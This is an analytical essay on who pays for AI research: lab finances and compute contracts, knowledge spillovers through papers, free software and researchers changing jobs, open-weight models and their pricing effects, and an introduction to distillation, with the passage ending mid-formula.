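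Sacra reports that OpenAI has also begun testing advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. If that works, advertisers will pay for some of the use that investors have been paying for.

Buyers noticed the change to metered prices. Buntz describes a short period when some large companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, until firms including Uber and Microsoft decided the cost was unsustainable and set limits. Some of the usage that labs recorded then probably wasn't worth its price to the buyers.

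### Whether investors will have to pay again

Tangermann's view that AI is cheap only while investors subsidise it fits OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic before 2026 and the heaviest flat-rate subscribers. It is a poor fit for Anthropic's API customers in 2026, who as a group paid well above what it cost to serve them and also paid for most of the company's research. But Anthropic is only one company, and it was growing unusually fast. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, concludes that Anthropic has become a real business but may not keep growing fast enough to pay for the compute it has promised to buy.

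Those promises total about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About half falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026. That is about $17.5 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Adding its other third-quarter costs, excluding donations, brings the total to about $23 billion a quarter, so revenue would have to rise by more than a third to cover it. This calculation is rough because some of the money may buy equipment that lasts for years. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, so one more quarter of similar growth would be enough.

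Anthropic had reasons to sign long contracts. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. An extra request that quarter therefore probably cost Anthropic more to serve than its average request. Long contracts should lower costs if there are enough customers to use the capacity.

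*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the total value of seven large infrastructure deals at $630 billion, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, and many pay by use and can leave at any time.

If demand grows as Anthropic expects, customers will pay for the new capacity and the research done on it. If it doesn't, Anthropic will have capacity it can't sell at a price that covers its cost. It would lose the least money by cutting prices to fill that capacity, since any price above the cost of power and other running expenses is better than leaving the machines idle. Downstream companies would then get cheap access that Anthropic hadn't planned to give them, and Anthropic's shareholders would pay for it.

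## Published research, shared tools and people who change jobs

Buying access to a model teaches a company very little about how to build one. That knowledge spreads through research papers, free software and employees who change jobs. The best-known example began at Google in 2017 with the paper "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer.

### The Transformer paper

At the time, the best translation programs used recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so spreading the work over more chips doesn't help much. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which replaces recurrence with attention, a calculation that scores how relevant each word in a sentence is to every other word and uses the scores to combine their information. A computer can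 do this for all the words at once. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips, the larger Transformer model beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares machine translations with human ones.

In "Attention Is All You Need", Google's researchers published almost all the details of their work, including the equations, the number and size of the layers, the training settings and the code. They trained on a public dataset of about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, and their smaller model took 12 hours to train on one machine, so a university group could have repeated the project.

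They also reported the results of 18 changes to the smaller model, so readers did not have to run those tests themselves. Cutting it from six layers to two lowered its score by about two BLEU points. Replacing their formula for marking word order with one the model learned made almost no difference. These results probably cover only a small part of what the team tried, since a footnote credits one author, Niki Parmar, with testing "countless model variants".

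Nearly every large language model now uses some version of the Transformer, the T in ChatGPT. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that by 2023, switching to Transformers from LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced, had cut the computing needed to reach a given performance about 350-fold. They extrapolated from much smaller models, so the figure is rough, but even a 35-fold cut would be very large.

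By 2023, several of the Google researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" had left and founded Cohere, Adept, Character.AI, NEAR Protocol and Inceptive, according to Axios' *Investing in the "AI mafias"* (2023). Niki Parmar, a co-founder of Adept, told Fortune (2022) that Google set up its AI research to improve existing products, not to create new kinds of product. Analytics India Magazine reports that Google hesitated to release its LaMDA chatbot because it feared for its image, and that Noam Shazeer and a colleague founded Character.AI to bring the technology to the public. Google also kept its data, computers and billions of users, which other companies don't get by reading its papers.

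### What a paper saves its reader

A paper mostly saves its readers from repeating failed experiments. This matters because most of a lab's research compute goes on experiments and other preparation. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of models it released. Another company that knew in advance exactly what would work could, in principle, have reproduced those models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute.

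A developer using published research still has to experiment, partly because improvements interfere with one another. Gundlach and colleagues measured several published improvements separately on small models. Multiplying the gains together suggested that a model with all of them would need 21.7 times less computing than an LSTM, but when they built that model, it needed 7.9 times less. Developers therefore have to find out which improvements work together, and the answer may change with the size of the model.

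Published results can also be wrong. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. The rule was based on small experiments and recommended too little text for large models. A 2022 paper corrected it, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold saving in computing. They caution that nobody knows which rule many developers were using, but any who followed the first paper used more computing than they needed.

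Many later papers also leave out more than the Transformer paper did. Google's researchers used public data and one machine. Developers that release large models today rarely share their data, and few readers could afford the computers needed to reproduce the work. Even a complete description of the method omits much of what an experienced team knows, such as how to tell a few days into a training run that something has gone wrong.

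### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 and the first reasoning model

Followers have sometimes managed with much less than a full paper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small group of academics tried to match AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They knew the outline of the design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or the training method. Within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold. On proteins from a contest that AlphaFold 2 had entered, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes matched the real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. It used 64 chips for four weeks, perhaps half as much computing as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the academics published theirs, which gave everyone else the missing details for free.

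The second case is o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several labs released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used about a tenth as much computing for its R1 model as OpenAI used for o1, though Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative. Epoch had also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

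These cases resemble Arrow's example of a heat-resistant metal, where the news that something is possible is itself valuable. Epoch AI compares them to the four-minute mile. Once one lab has succeeded, others know that the effort is likely to succeed and assign more people to it.

But Epoch AI chose two cases in which copying worked, and there is no count of failed attempts. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the gap between the discovery and the copies was longer than the release dates suggest. Some of the companies that followed may already have been working on the same idea. DeepSeek and Anthropic also had skilled researchers and strong models of their own to build on, so copying still took money and expertise.

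### What two Chinese labs still spent on experiments

If copying made experiments unnecessary, labs behind the frontier would spend most of their research compute on final training runs. Two such labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared them with OpenAI.

| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Spent on everything else |
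|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Zhipu, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

MiniMax spent more than three dollars on experiments and other preparation for every dollar it spent on final runs, and Zhipu spent about seven. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a higher share on final runs than OpenAI did. MiniMax's share is higher, but Zhipu's only barely, and about two-fifths of MiniMax's final-run spending is an uncertain estimate for one video model. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, but Epoch AI's later essay concludes more firmly that spillovers are not large enough to remove the cost of experiments.

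That conclusion is right but limited, because the share spent on final runs is a poor measure of how much a follower saves. A lab that learns from others which ten ideas to avoid can spend the savings on testing ten new ones, leaving the share unchanged. The amounts in the last column may be more useful. MiniMax spent about one-fortieth as much as OpenAI on everything except final runs and still released models that people wanted to use, although they were weaker than OpenAI's. Its spending also doesn't show how much it would have needed without others to learn from.

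### Technical reports as shared research

China's leading labs publish unusually detailed technical reports with their models. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) argues that these reports let the labs learn from one another without paying for the same research twice. Suppose five labs want to test the same ten ideas at $2 million per test. Working separately, they spend $100 million in total. If they divide the ideas equally and publish the results, they spend $20 million. The real saving would be smaller, since each lab has to check the good ideas again on its own model.

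Lambert contrasts this with ordinary open-source software, whose users share the cost of maintaining it by finding bugs and writing new features. People who download a model rarely send improvements back, and the developer pays almost the whole cost of making it. Openness does make the next model cheaper to develop, both for the lab that published and for its peers. Closed labs can read the same reports, but Lambert thinks they gain less because they are some months ahead and have often already learned what the reports contain.

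The system works less well when companies take an open tool and develop it privately, because their improvements stop reaching everyone else and the public version falls behind. Lambert's main example is reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many strong models need this kind of training, and he says no truly open recipe exists for doing it at large scale. He thinks the same pressure explains why Chinese labs don't share one base model to save money. To build the best model, a lab has to fit its own hardware, data and software together, and all three keep changing.

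Lambert's argument is plausible, but he gives no estimate of how much the labs save. Zhipu, one of the companies he has in mind, still spent nearly $190 million on experiments and preparation in a year.

### Free software

DeepSeek has said that it trained its models with PyTorch, a free library for building and training neural networks. It ran them on a private engine that it had developed from vLLM, free software that runs trained models efficiently. In 2025 DeepSeek considered releasing the whole engine, but the engine had branched off from an early version of vLLM more than a year before, and the two had since diverged. Some of DeepSeek's work still reached the public version. *How we optimized vLLM for DeepSeek-R1* (Goin, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Red Hat, a software company, and other vLLM developers were building DeepSeek's techniques into vLLM.

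vLLM did not come from a frontier lab. The University of California, Berkeley, contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation, a nonprofit that now hosts both projects. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, counts more than 5.6 million installations a month and support for over 1,000 model designs. A change that works on one chip can fail on another, so the project tests its code on many kinds of hardware, and partner organisations lend it machines worth millions of dollars a year. According to Smith, in *Project Update*, people from more than 50 major companies have contributed code. Many of those companies sell chips, cloud computing or support, and they sell more when popular software runs well on their products. A downstream company that runs its own model gets vLLM for free, but it has chipmakers, cloud companies and a university to thank for much of it.

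PyTorch is closer to the usual picture of one company paying for everyone. Meta developed and released it in 2017, and its users include OpenAI, Tesla and Airbnb. Yue and Nagle (2025) found in *Igniting Innovation* that Meta's employees made 71% of the changes to the code up to 2024, other companies' employees made 18%, and everyone else made 11%.

In September 2022 Meta handed control of PyTorch to the new PyTorch Foundation, whose board included Meta's rivals Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia (Meta, *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research*, 2022). The code was free before and after the handover, so Yue and Nagle could study the effect of control by itself. Participation by other companies rose by about a quarter, while Meta's eventually fell. The increase came from chipmakers, which before the handover had risked losing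 their work adapting PyTorch to their chips if Meta dropped support for them. App developers and cloud companies, which could use the code whoever controlled it, contributed no more than before.

Product companies have therefore benefited from PyTorch mostly at Meta's expense. That alone doesn't make Meta's spending a subsidy in the regulators' sense. Meta runs its own products on PyTorch and would have needed something like it anyway, so the extra users added little to its costs.

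### People who change jobs

Shazeer's career shows how much labs will pay for what a researcher knows. Google paid more than $2 billion to get him and part of his team back from Character.AI. In June 2026 he left Google again to join OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios notes that such people bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running very large experiments, which their new employers could not get from papers or code.

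When researchers change jobs, their old employer usually receives nothing, so the knowledge they take with them is a spillover. But the company that hires them still pays for it. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million. When labs bid against one another like this, much of the value of one lab's research goes to the people who did it, and the rival that hires them pays for most of what it gets.

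Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, measured what ordinary companies gain by hiring AI staff from other firms. From about 460 million job records for 2010–2023, they picked out 1.2 million people whose job titles or descriptions mentioned AI skills. They then traced which firms 3,502 listed American companies had hired AI staff from, and calculated the share of AI staff at those firms. When that share was 10% higher, the hiring company's sales were about 0.05% higher for the same labour, capital and materials. The effect is tiny, but AI staff made up only about 0.2% of the workforce. Relative to their numbers, it was two to three times as large as for other IT workers.

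Better-run companies may hire from better places. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce noncompete agreements, which affect hiring but have little to do with how well a company is run. The effect was still positive. They also found that companies gained mainly when they hired from firms with flat hierarchies or a habit of experimenting. However, their measure of flatness is questionable because it divides a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, and a higher score counts as flatter. A firm with 60,000 employees and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a startup with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. The result may therefore partly reflect a benefit of hiring from large companies.

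### Whether copying helps weaker labs more

Spillovers help leading labs as well as weaker ones, though weaker labs have the most to learn. OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's reports, and the labs with the most money can hire the most people. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

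A lab with more compute can also gain more from the same published method, because some methods save more at larger scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If one lab had ten times as much compute as another, and the larger lab saved 29-fold while the smaller saved 7.9-fold, the gap in their effective compute would grow from tenfold to about 37-fold, although both would be far better off than before. If the method instead halved the computing both labs needed, the gap would stay at tenfold.

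Epoch AI concludes that spillovers probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. This seems right for labs trying to overtake the frontier, but labs trying to stay a few months behind it don't need spillovers to make up for the whole gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up when everyone gets the same improvements in chips and methods. In the model, catching up takes longer if frontier labs keep their improvements secret, but it still happens in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

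The compute gap matters much less to product companies, because they aren't trying to train the best model. Most of them can't use a technical report. Lambert thinks a company using AI off the shelf will almost always pay more with open models than with a closed, hosted service, whose owner spreads its costs over many customers. Such companies gain from published research mainly when it gives them more suppliers to choose from. Within months of o1's release, for example, they could buy a reasoning model from several labs, which limited what OpenAI could charge.

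Intercom is an exception, because it has its own AI researchers. It can hire people who have worked at labs, apply published training methods to its own data and run the resulting model on free software. At first the labs lose nothing, because a customer that knows more about AI can build a better product and may buy more from them. They lose sales when the customer learns enough to replace the model it was buying, as Intercom did for Fin.

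## Downloadable model weights

Intercom could drop the lab's model because another developer had already trained one and let anybody download it for free. Intercom only had to pay to adapt that model for Fin. A company that builds on open weights pays for computers and testing, and usually for some training, but very little of that money reaches the developer that did the research.

### From download to product

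A company has to check the licence first. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences, allow almost any use, including commercial use, without payment. By the end of 2025 the leading Chinese models were released under one of the two, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development*.

Some developers add conditions for large users. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, requires any product that uses its Kimi K2.5 model to display the model's name prominently if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A customer of the coding tool Cursor quoted the clause in a forum thread, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. In a 2026 investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China found that new licences require some large commercial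 users to negotiate separate agreements. Such a clause gives the developer a way to recover some of its research costs from the companies that gain most.

The next choice is where to run the model. Hosts such as Together AI, Groq and Fireworks AI run other developers' models on their own chips and sell access by the token, much as a lab sells its API. A company can also run the weights on servers it rents or owns, using free software such as vLLM. Digital Realty, a data centre operator, does this for its internal chat system so that sensitive data never reaches an outside lab.

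Many companies then fine-tune the model on their own data. AT&T does this and finds that for some tasks the result matches or beats a closed model. Companies then test the model, which can take a lot of work. The food-delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it had tried or downloaded models from six or more Chinese labs. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash put into use 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

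Few companies move everything to the new model at once. AT&T uses a router, a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it well. The router cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026).

### Many hosts selling the same model

In the earlier example, a rival downloaded a lab's weights, served each unit for $1 and charged $1.10. A second host with the same costs can offer the same model for $1.05, and a third for $1.02. Customers have little reason to pay more for identical weights, so the price falls towards $1. A host whose chips can serve a unit for $0.90 might charge $0.99 and keep nine cents, but it earns that margin by running its computers efficiently. None of the hosts has to earn back the lab's $2 billion, so their customers don't pay towards it.

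Only the owner of a closed model and its partners can sell it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies hosting DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five outlets sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

Nagle and Yue also found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only –0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in price (on a logarithmic scale). The direction of causation is also unclear, since a model that is cheap to run may attract more hosts. The low prices themselves are better evidence of competition. Nearly all of the open models cost less than $1 per million tokens, and many cost less than 10 cents.

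### When a company should run the model itself

A company that runs its own servers avoids the host's charge per token, but it has to pay for the servers and the people who maintain them even when nobody is using the model. If F is this fixed monthly cost, p is the API price per conversation and v is the extra cost of one more conversation on the company's own servers, self-hosting is cheaper above

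**break-even volume = F / (p – v)**

The customer-support conversation from earlier, with 20,000 tokens sent and 1,000 written, can serve as the unit. Suppose a company rents a server with eight AI chips for $15,000 a month, about $20 an hour, and spends $20,000 a month on engineers' time. An extra conversation costs almost nothing until the server is full and the company has to rent another, so v is close to zero and F is $35,000 a month.

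These costs and the two server capacities in the table are assumptions. The closed-model prices are OpenAI's list prices from summer 2026. The last row applies $0.23 per million tokens, the average price Nagle and Yue found for open models in 2025, to the whole conversation.

| What the company would otherwise buy | Price per conversation | Break-even if a server handles 1 million conversations a month | Break-even if it handles 5 million |
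|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 cents | 270,000 a month | 270,000 a month |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.52 cents | never | 9.6 million a month |
| An open model from a host | 0.48 cents | never | 13.5 million a month |

The first row makes self-hosting look better than it is. If an open model can do the work, the company doesn't need Sol and should compare its own servers with the cheapest adequate service, which will often be a host selling the same weights. At a fee of half a cent per conversation, a server that handles a million conversations saves about $5,000 but costs $15,000 to rent, so adding servers to handle more conversations increases the loss.

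The cost of each request therefore depends more on how busy the servers are than on almost anything else. If a shop runs its own model, its customers ask most of their questions during the day and the server sits idle at night. A specialist host can fill those hours with other companies' requests, which is why it can charge less than most of its customers would spend running the model themselves.

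The break-even point in the last row is about 280 billion tokens a month. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, or about 1.35 trillion a month, and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models. If those models handle a similar share of its tokens, AT&T is well past that point. Airbnb's AI assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, or 2.4 million a month, which would fall short of the break-even point if they are about as long as the example. Airbnb uses a US-based provider's servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Smaller companies may run their own models to keep data private, but they probably won't save money.

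### What buyers chose in 2025

Nagle and Yue wanted to know how much companies would save by using open models wherever they were good enough. They studied OpenRouter, which charges a 5.5% fee to pass requests from customers' software to more than 60 providers of open and closed models. They matched each model's daily usage and prices from May to September 2025 with its scores on public tests of science, general knowledge and coding, and with ratings from people who compared two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

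| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | about 80% | about 20% |
| Share of revenue | about 96% | about 4% |
| Average price per million tokens, summer 2025 | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| Average score on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, relative to closed models | 100% | 89.6% |

The averages are weighted by model usage and cover only the price of input tokens, which far outnumber output tokens.

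Performance doesn't fully explain why closed models were so popular. When Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and test scores, open models got between 63% and 88% less use. The comparison covered 82 to 264 models, depending on which tests they included, and in some versions the gap was not statistically significant. Many closed models also had open alternatives that were better and cheaper. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B got far less use than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although it scored higher on science (75% against 67%) and coding (52% against 46%) and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

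Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week from June to August, they assumed that every user of a closed model switched if an open model was both cheaper and better on a given test. They repeated this with four tests and three rules for choosing among the alternatives. Estimated spending fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%, and average test scores rose by about 14%.

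The headline estimate of $24.8 billion a year in possible savings is 70.6% of an estimated $35.1 billion market for model access in 2025. That market estimate is much less reliable than the percentage. It starts from a venture capital firm's figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year and assumes that spending kept growing exponentially. OpenAI took in only about $13 billion that year, including revenue from ChatGPT, and Anthropic took in far less. Unless Google and a few others sold far more access than either, the market was much smaller than $35.1 billion, and the possible savings were much smaller too.

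Even the percentage depends on test scores being a good guide to usefulness, and on the new model using the same number of tokens for the same job. Some of the savings also didn't require an open model. Nagle and Yue note that many buyers could have saved money by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper one.

Most of the $24.8 billion saved would have come out of the labs' revenue. Some of that revenue paid for research, though it is hard to say how much, so the saving is not a net gain for the economy. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's earlier inference margin at 38%. At that margin, running the model would account for about $1.15 of the average closed-model price of $1.86, and that $1.15 is five times the price of an open model. If that is roughly right, open models were cheaper mainly because they took less computing to run, and the lack of a research charge explains less than half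 of the price gap.

Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would pay if those models disappeared. Using the same market estimate, they found that switching to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good would have cost these users between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. In 2025, open models saved their users much less than they could have.

### Why buyers pay for closed models

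Some reasons for paying more are sensible. A team that has spent months adapting its instructions and software to one model has to repeat much of that work to switch. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Large labs may also accept legal responsibility that a small host won't, and some companies worry about the security of models from China. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle accepts that switching can be expensive at first even when it saves money later.

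Test scores are also an imperfect measure of quality. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in public software. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the gap between them was wider on broader tests. OpenAI later stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce some answers from memory. A buyer who tried both models on real work might reasonably have paid more for GPT-5, despite its small lead on the test.

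Other reasons come from misunderstanding. Nagle has met companies that think an open model will make their data public, or that a Chinese model will send their questions to China even if it runs on their own computers. Managers may also prefer a well-known supplier because nobody will blame them for choosing it. Nagle and Yue can't tell how much each reason matters. If most of the gap comes from misunderstanding, it should shrink as buyers learn more, whereas a gap caused by a real difference in quality would last until open models caught up.

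### How Cursor built on Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model for its own product. The announcement did not mention Moonshot's Kimi models, but users found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. In a public reply that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to see its model "provide the foundation", adding that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

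Cursor compared several base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming, how well they tracked a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so it takes little compute to run for its size.

Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of text, most of it code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted realistic programming tasks many times and training favoured the better solutions. The tasks ran in an imitation of Cursor's own product, with the same tools. Cursor rewarded good style and clear communication as well as working code, and penalised long answers, most steeply on easy tasks. Before the large training run, it tested part of the method on a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba.

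Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which Cursor calls comparable to the best systems. Cursor also reports 61.3 on CursorBench, but it built that benchmark from its own engineers' work, so outsiders can't easily check the result. Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it came close to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of their price.

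Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, but that comparison leaves out Moonshot's failed experiments. If four-fifths of development compute goes to work before the final run, as Epoch AI and Ai2 estimate, Moonshot used about five units of computing for each unit in its final run, compared with the three that Cursor added. Cursor must also have run experiments, so neither figure shows how much computing it would have needed to start from nothing.

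It is also unclear whether Cursor got the model for free. A commercial partnership may involve payment, and Moonshot's statement doesn't mention a sum. If Moonshot received a share of what Cursor paid Fireworks AI, Cursor covered some of the research cost. Airbnb and DoorDash are clearer cases, because both told the House committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer.

### How many companies use open models

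Open models have become much more popular since Nagle and Yue collected their data. The investor Tunguz reports that, by one later count, they handled 69.1% of tokens on OpenRouter for which the model type was known. On a similar service from the software company Vercel, their share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. They accounted for only about 14% of estimated spending there, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Vercel's token and spending shares imply that a token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much on average, about the same ratio as in 2025.

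Both services make it easy to change models, so they attract customers who are unusually willing to switch. Token counts can also jump when developers try out a new release. The figures are good evidence that some developers moved quickly, but they don't show what a typical company does.

The Financial Times reported on September 27, 2026 that the move to open models had spread beyond technology companies. AT&T planned to raise the share of its AI work on open models from about 40% to 70% within a year. In January, the dating app Tinder was on course to spend about $1 million a year on AI, and by July that had risen to $10 million. It began moving some requests from its non-technical users to open models, according to the Korean summary *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (이, 2026). Executives mentioned open models on investor calls six times as often in August and September as a year earlier,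 though these mentions do not necessarily mean much use.

AT&T plans to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat in the coming years, according to Holmes in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. If its use of AI keeps growing, the labs will keep their current sales to AT&T but miss out on new ones.

The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. Airbnb, for instance, uses customised versions of Qwen to talk to guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing, so this use doesn't appear in Alibaba's sales. The committees examined only three companies, which they chose as examples, so their report can't show how common such use is.

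By March 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. A derived model may be a student's experiment or a slightly compressed copy, so the number is a better measure of developers' interest than of commercial use.

Drawing on interviews with large companies, however, Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open models were still far from the norm in business, though more common in heavily regulated industries. Scott Likens, an AI engineering chief at the consultancy PwC, said clients often asked about open models but he had not seen them used at scale. Several executives were still running trials.

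These findings are compatible because a few very large users can move billions of tokens a day while most companies change nothing. Open models also tend to get high-volume, repetitive jobs, which use many tokens but cost little. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert argues that closed labs have made their money from the most valuable knowledge work, and that the open-model economy will grow more slowly as AI spreads more widely.

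### How open models limit closed prices

A company does not have to use an open model to benefit from it. Once a good one is available, a lab can't charge much more than the open model's price plus whatever its own model is worth on top:

**highest closed price = open price + extra value of the closed model + cost of switching, per use**

Suppose a shop spends $5 on staff for each conversation that AI fails to settle. An open model costs half a cent per conversation and settles 60 of every 100, while a closed model settles 65. The closed model would save the shop $25 in staff costs per 100 conversations, so the shop could pay up to 25.5 cents per conversation for it, ignoring switching costs. If a new open model settles 64, that limit falls to 5.5 cents. At 13 cents per conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol would be worth buying in the first case but not in the second.

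The limit is therefore low for easy work and high for difficult work. Tinder's technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable are already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times report. If he is right, an open model that matched those models would leave Tinder little reason to pay a lab more for those tasks, even if the labs' next models were better.

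Prices have fallen as this account predicts, at least for cheaper models. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that in October 2026, after OpenAI's 80% price cut to Luna, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and cut prices by 90% to match. But Anthropic was matching another closed model, and the two labs would compete even if nobody published weights. Cheaper chips and better software may also have played a part. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold down closed prices, but they can't separate this effect from the others with their data.

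If open models hold prices down, Nagle and Yue's estimate of what buyers would lose without them is too low. They assumed that the prices of closed models would stay the same, and counted only the extra cost to people who were using open models. Without that competition, labs could also raise prices for people already using closed models. Patience (2026) makes the same point in *Patience on AI*, arguing that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price".

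This also changes who pays for research. A lab that has to price its simpler models near the cost of running them must recover R from customers who need its best ones. A competitor's spending may be holding those prices down. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, three days after releasing a stronger closed model, and it makes no money directly from either. If the free model forces Anthropic to cut a price, Anthropic's customers save money because of research that Meta's shareholders paid for, even if they never use Meta's model.

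## Training on another lab's outputs

A lab that keeps its weights private still returns text to its customers, and another developer can train a model on that text. This practice, called distillation, can give that developer some of the gains from the lab's research for only the price of the tokens.

### How distillation works

The developer chooses prompts that cover what its model should learn, such as maths problems or reports of software bugs. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and collects the answers, usually throwing out the bad ones. It then trains the weaker model, the student, to predict each answer one token at a time, adjusting the parameters so that the teacher's next token becomes more likely. Pretraining works the same way, except that people wrote most of the text.

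Training examples have become much longer. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from the online textbook RLHF Book, lists some influential public datasets. Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt, because reasoning datasets include both the answer and the steps towards it. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

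The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, uses more information from the teacher. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a teacher completing "Your parcel is" gives 60% to "delayed", 30% to "late" and 10% to "lost". Hinton's method trains the student to match all three numbers, by minimising

**full-probability loss = –Σ p(token) × log q(token)**

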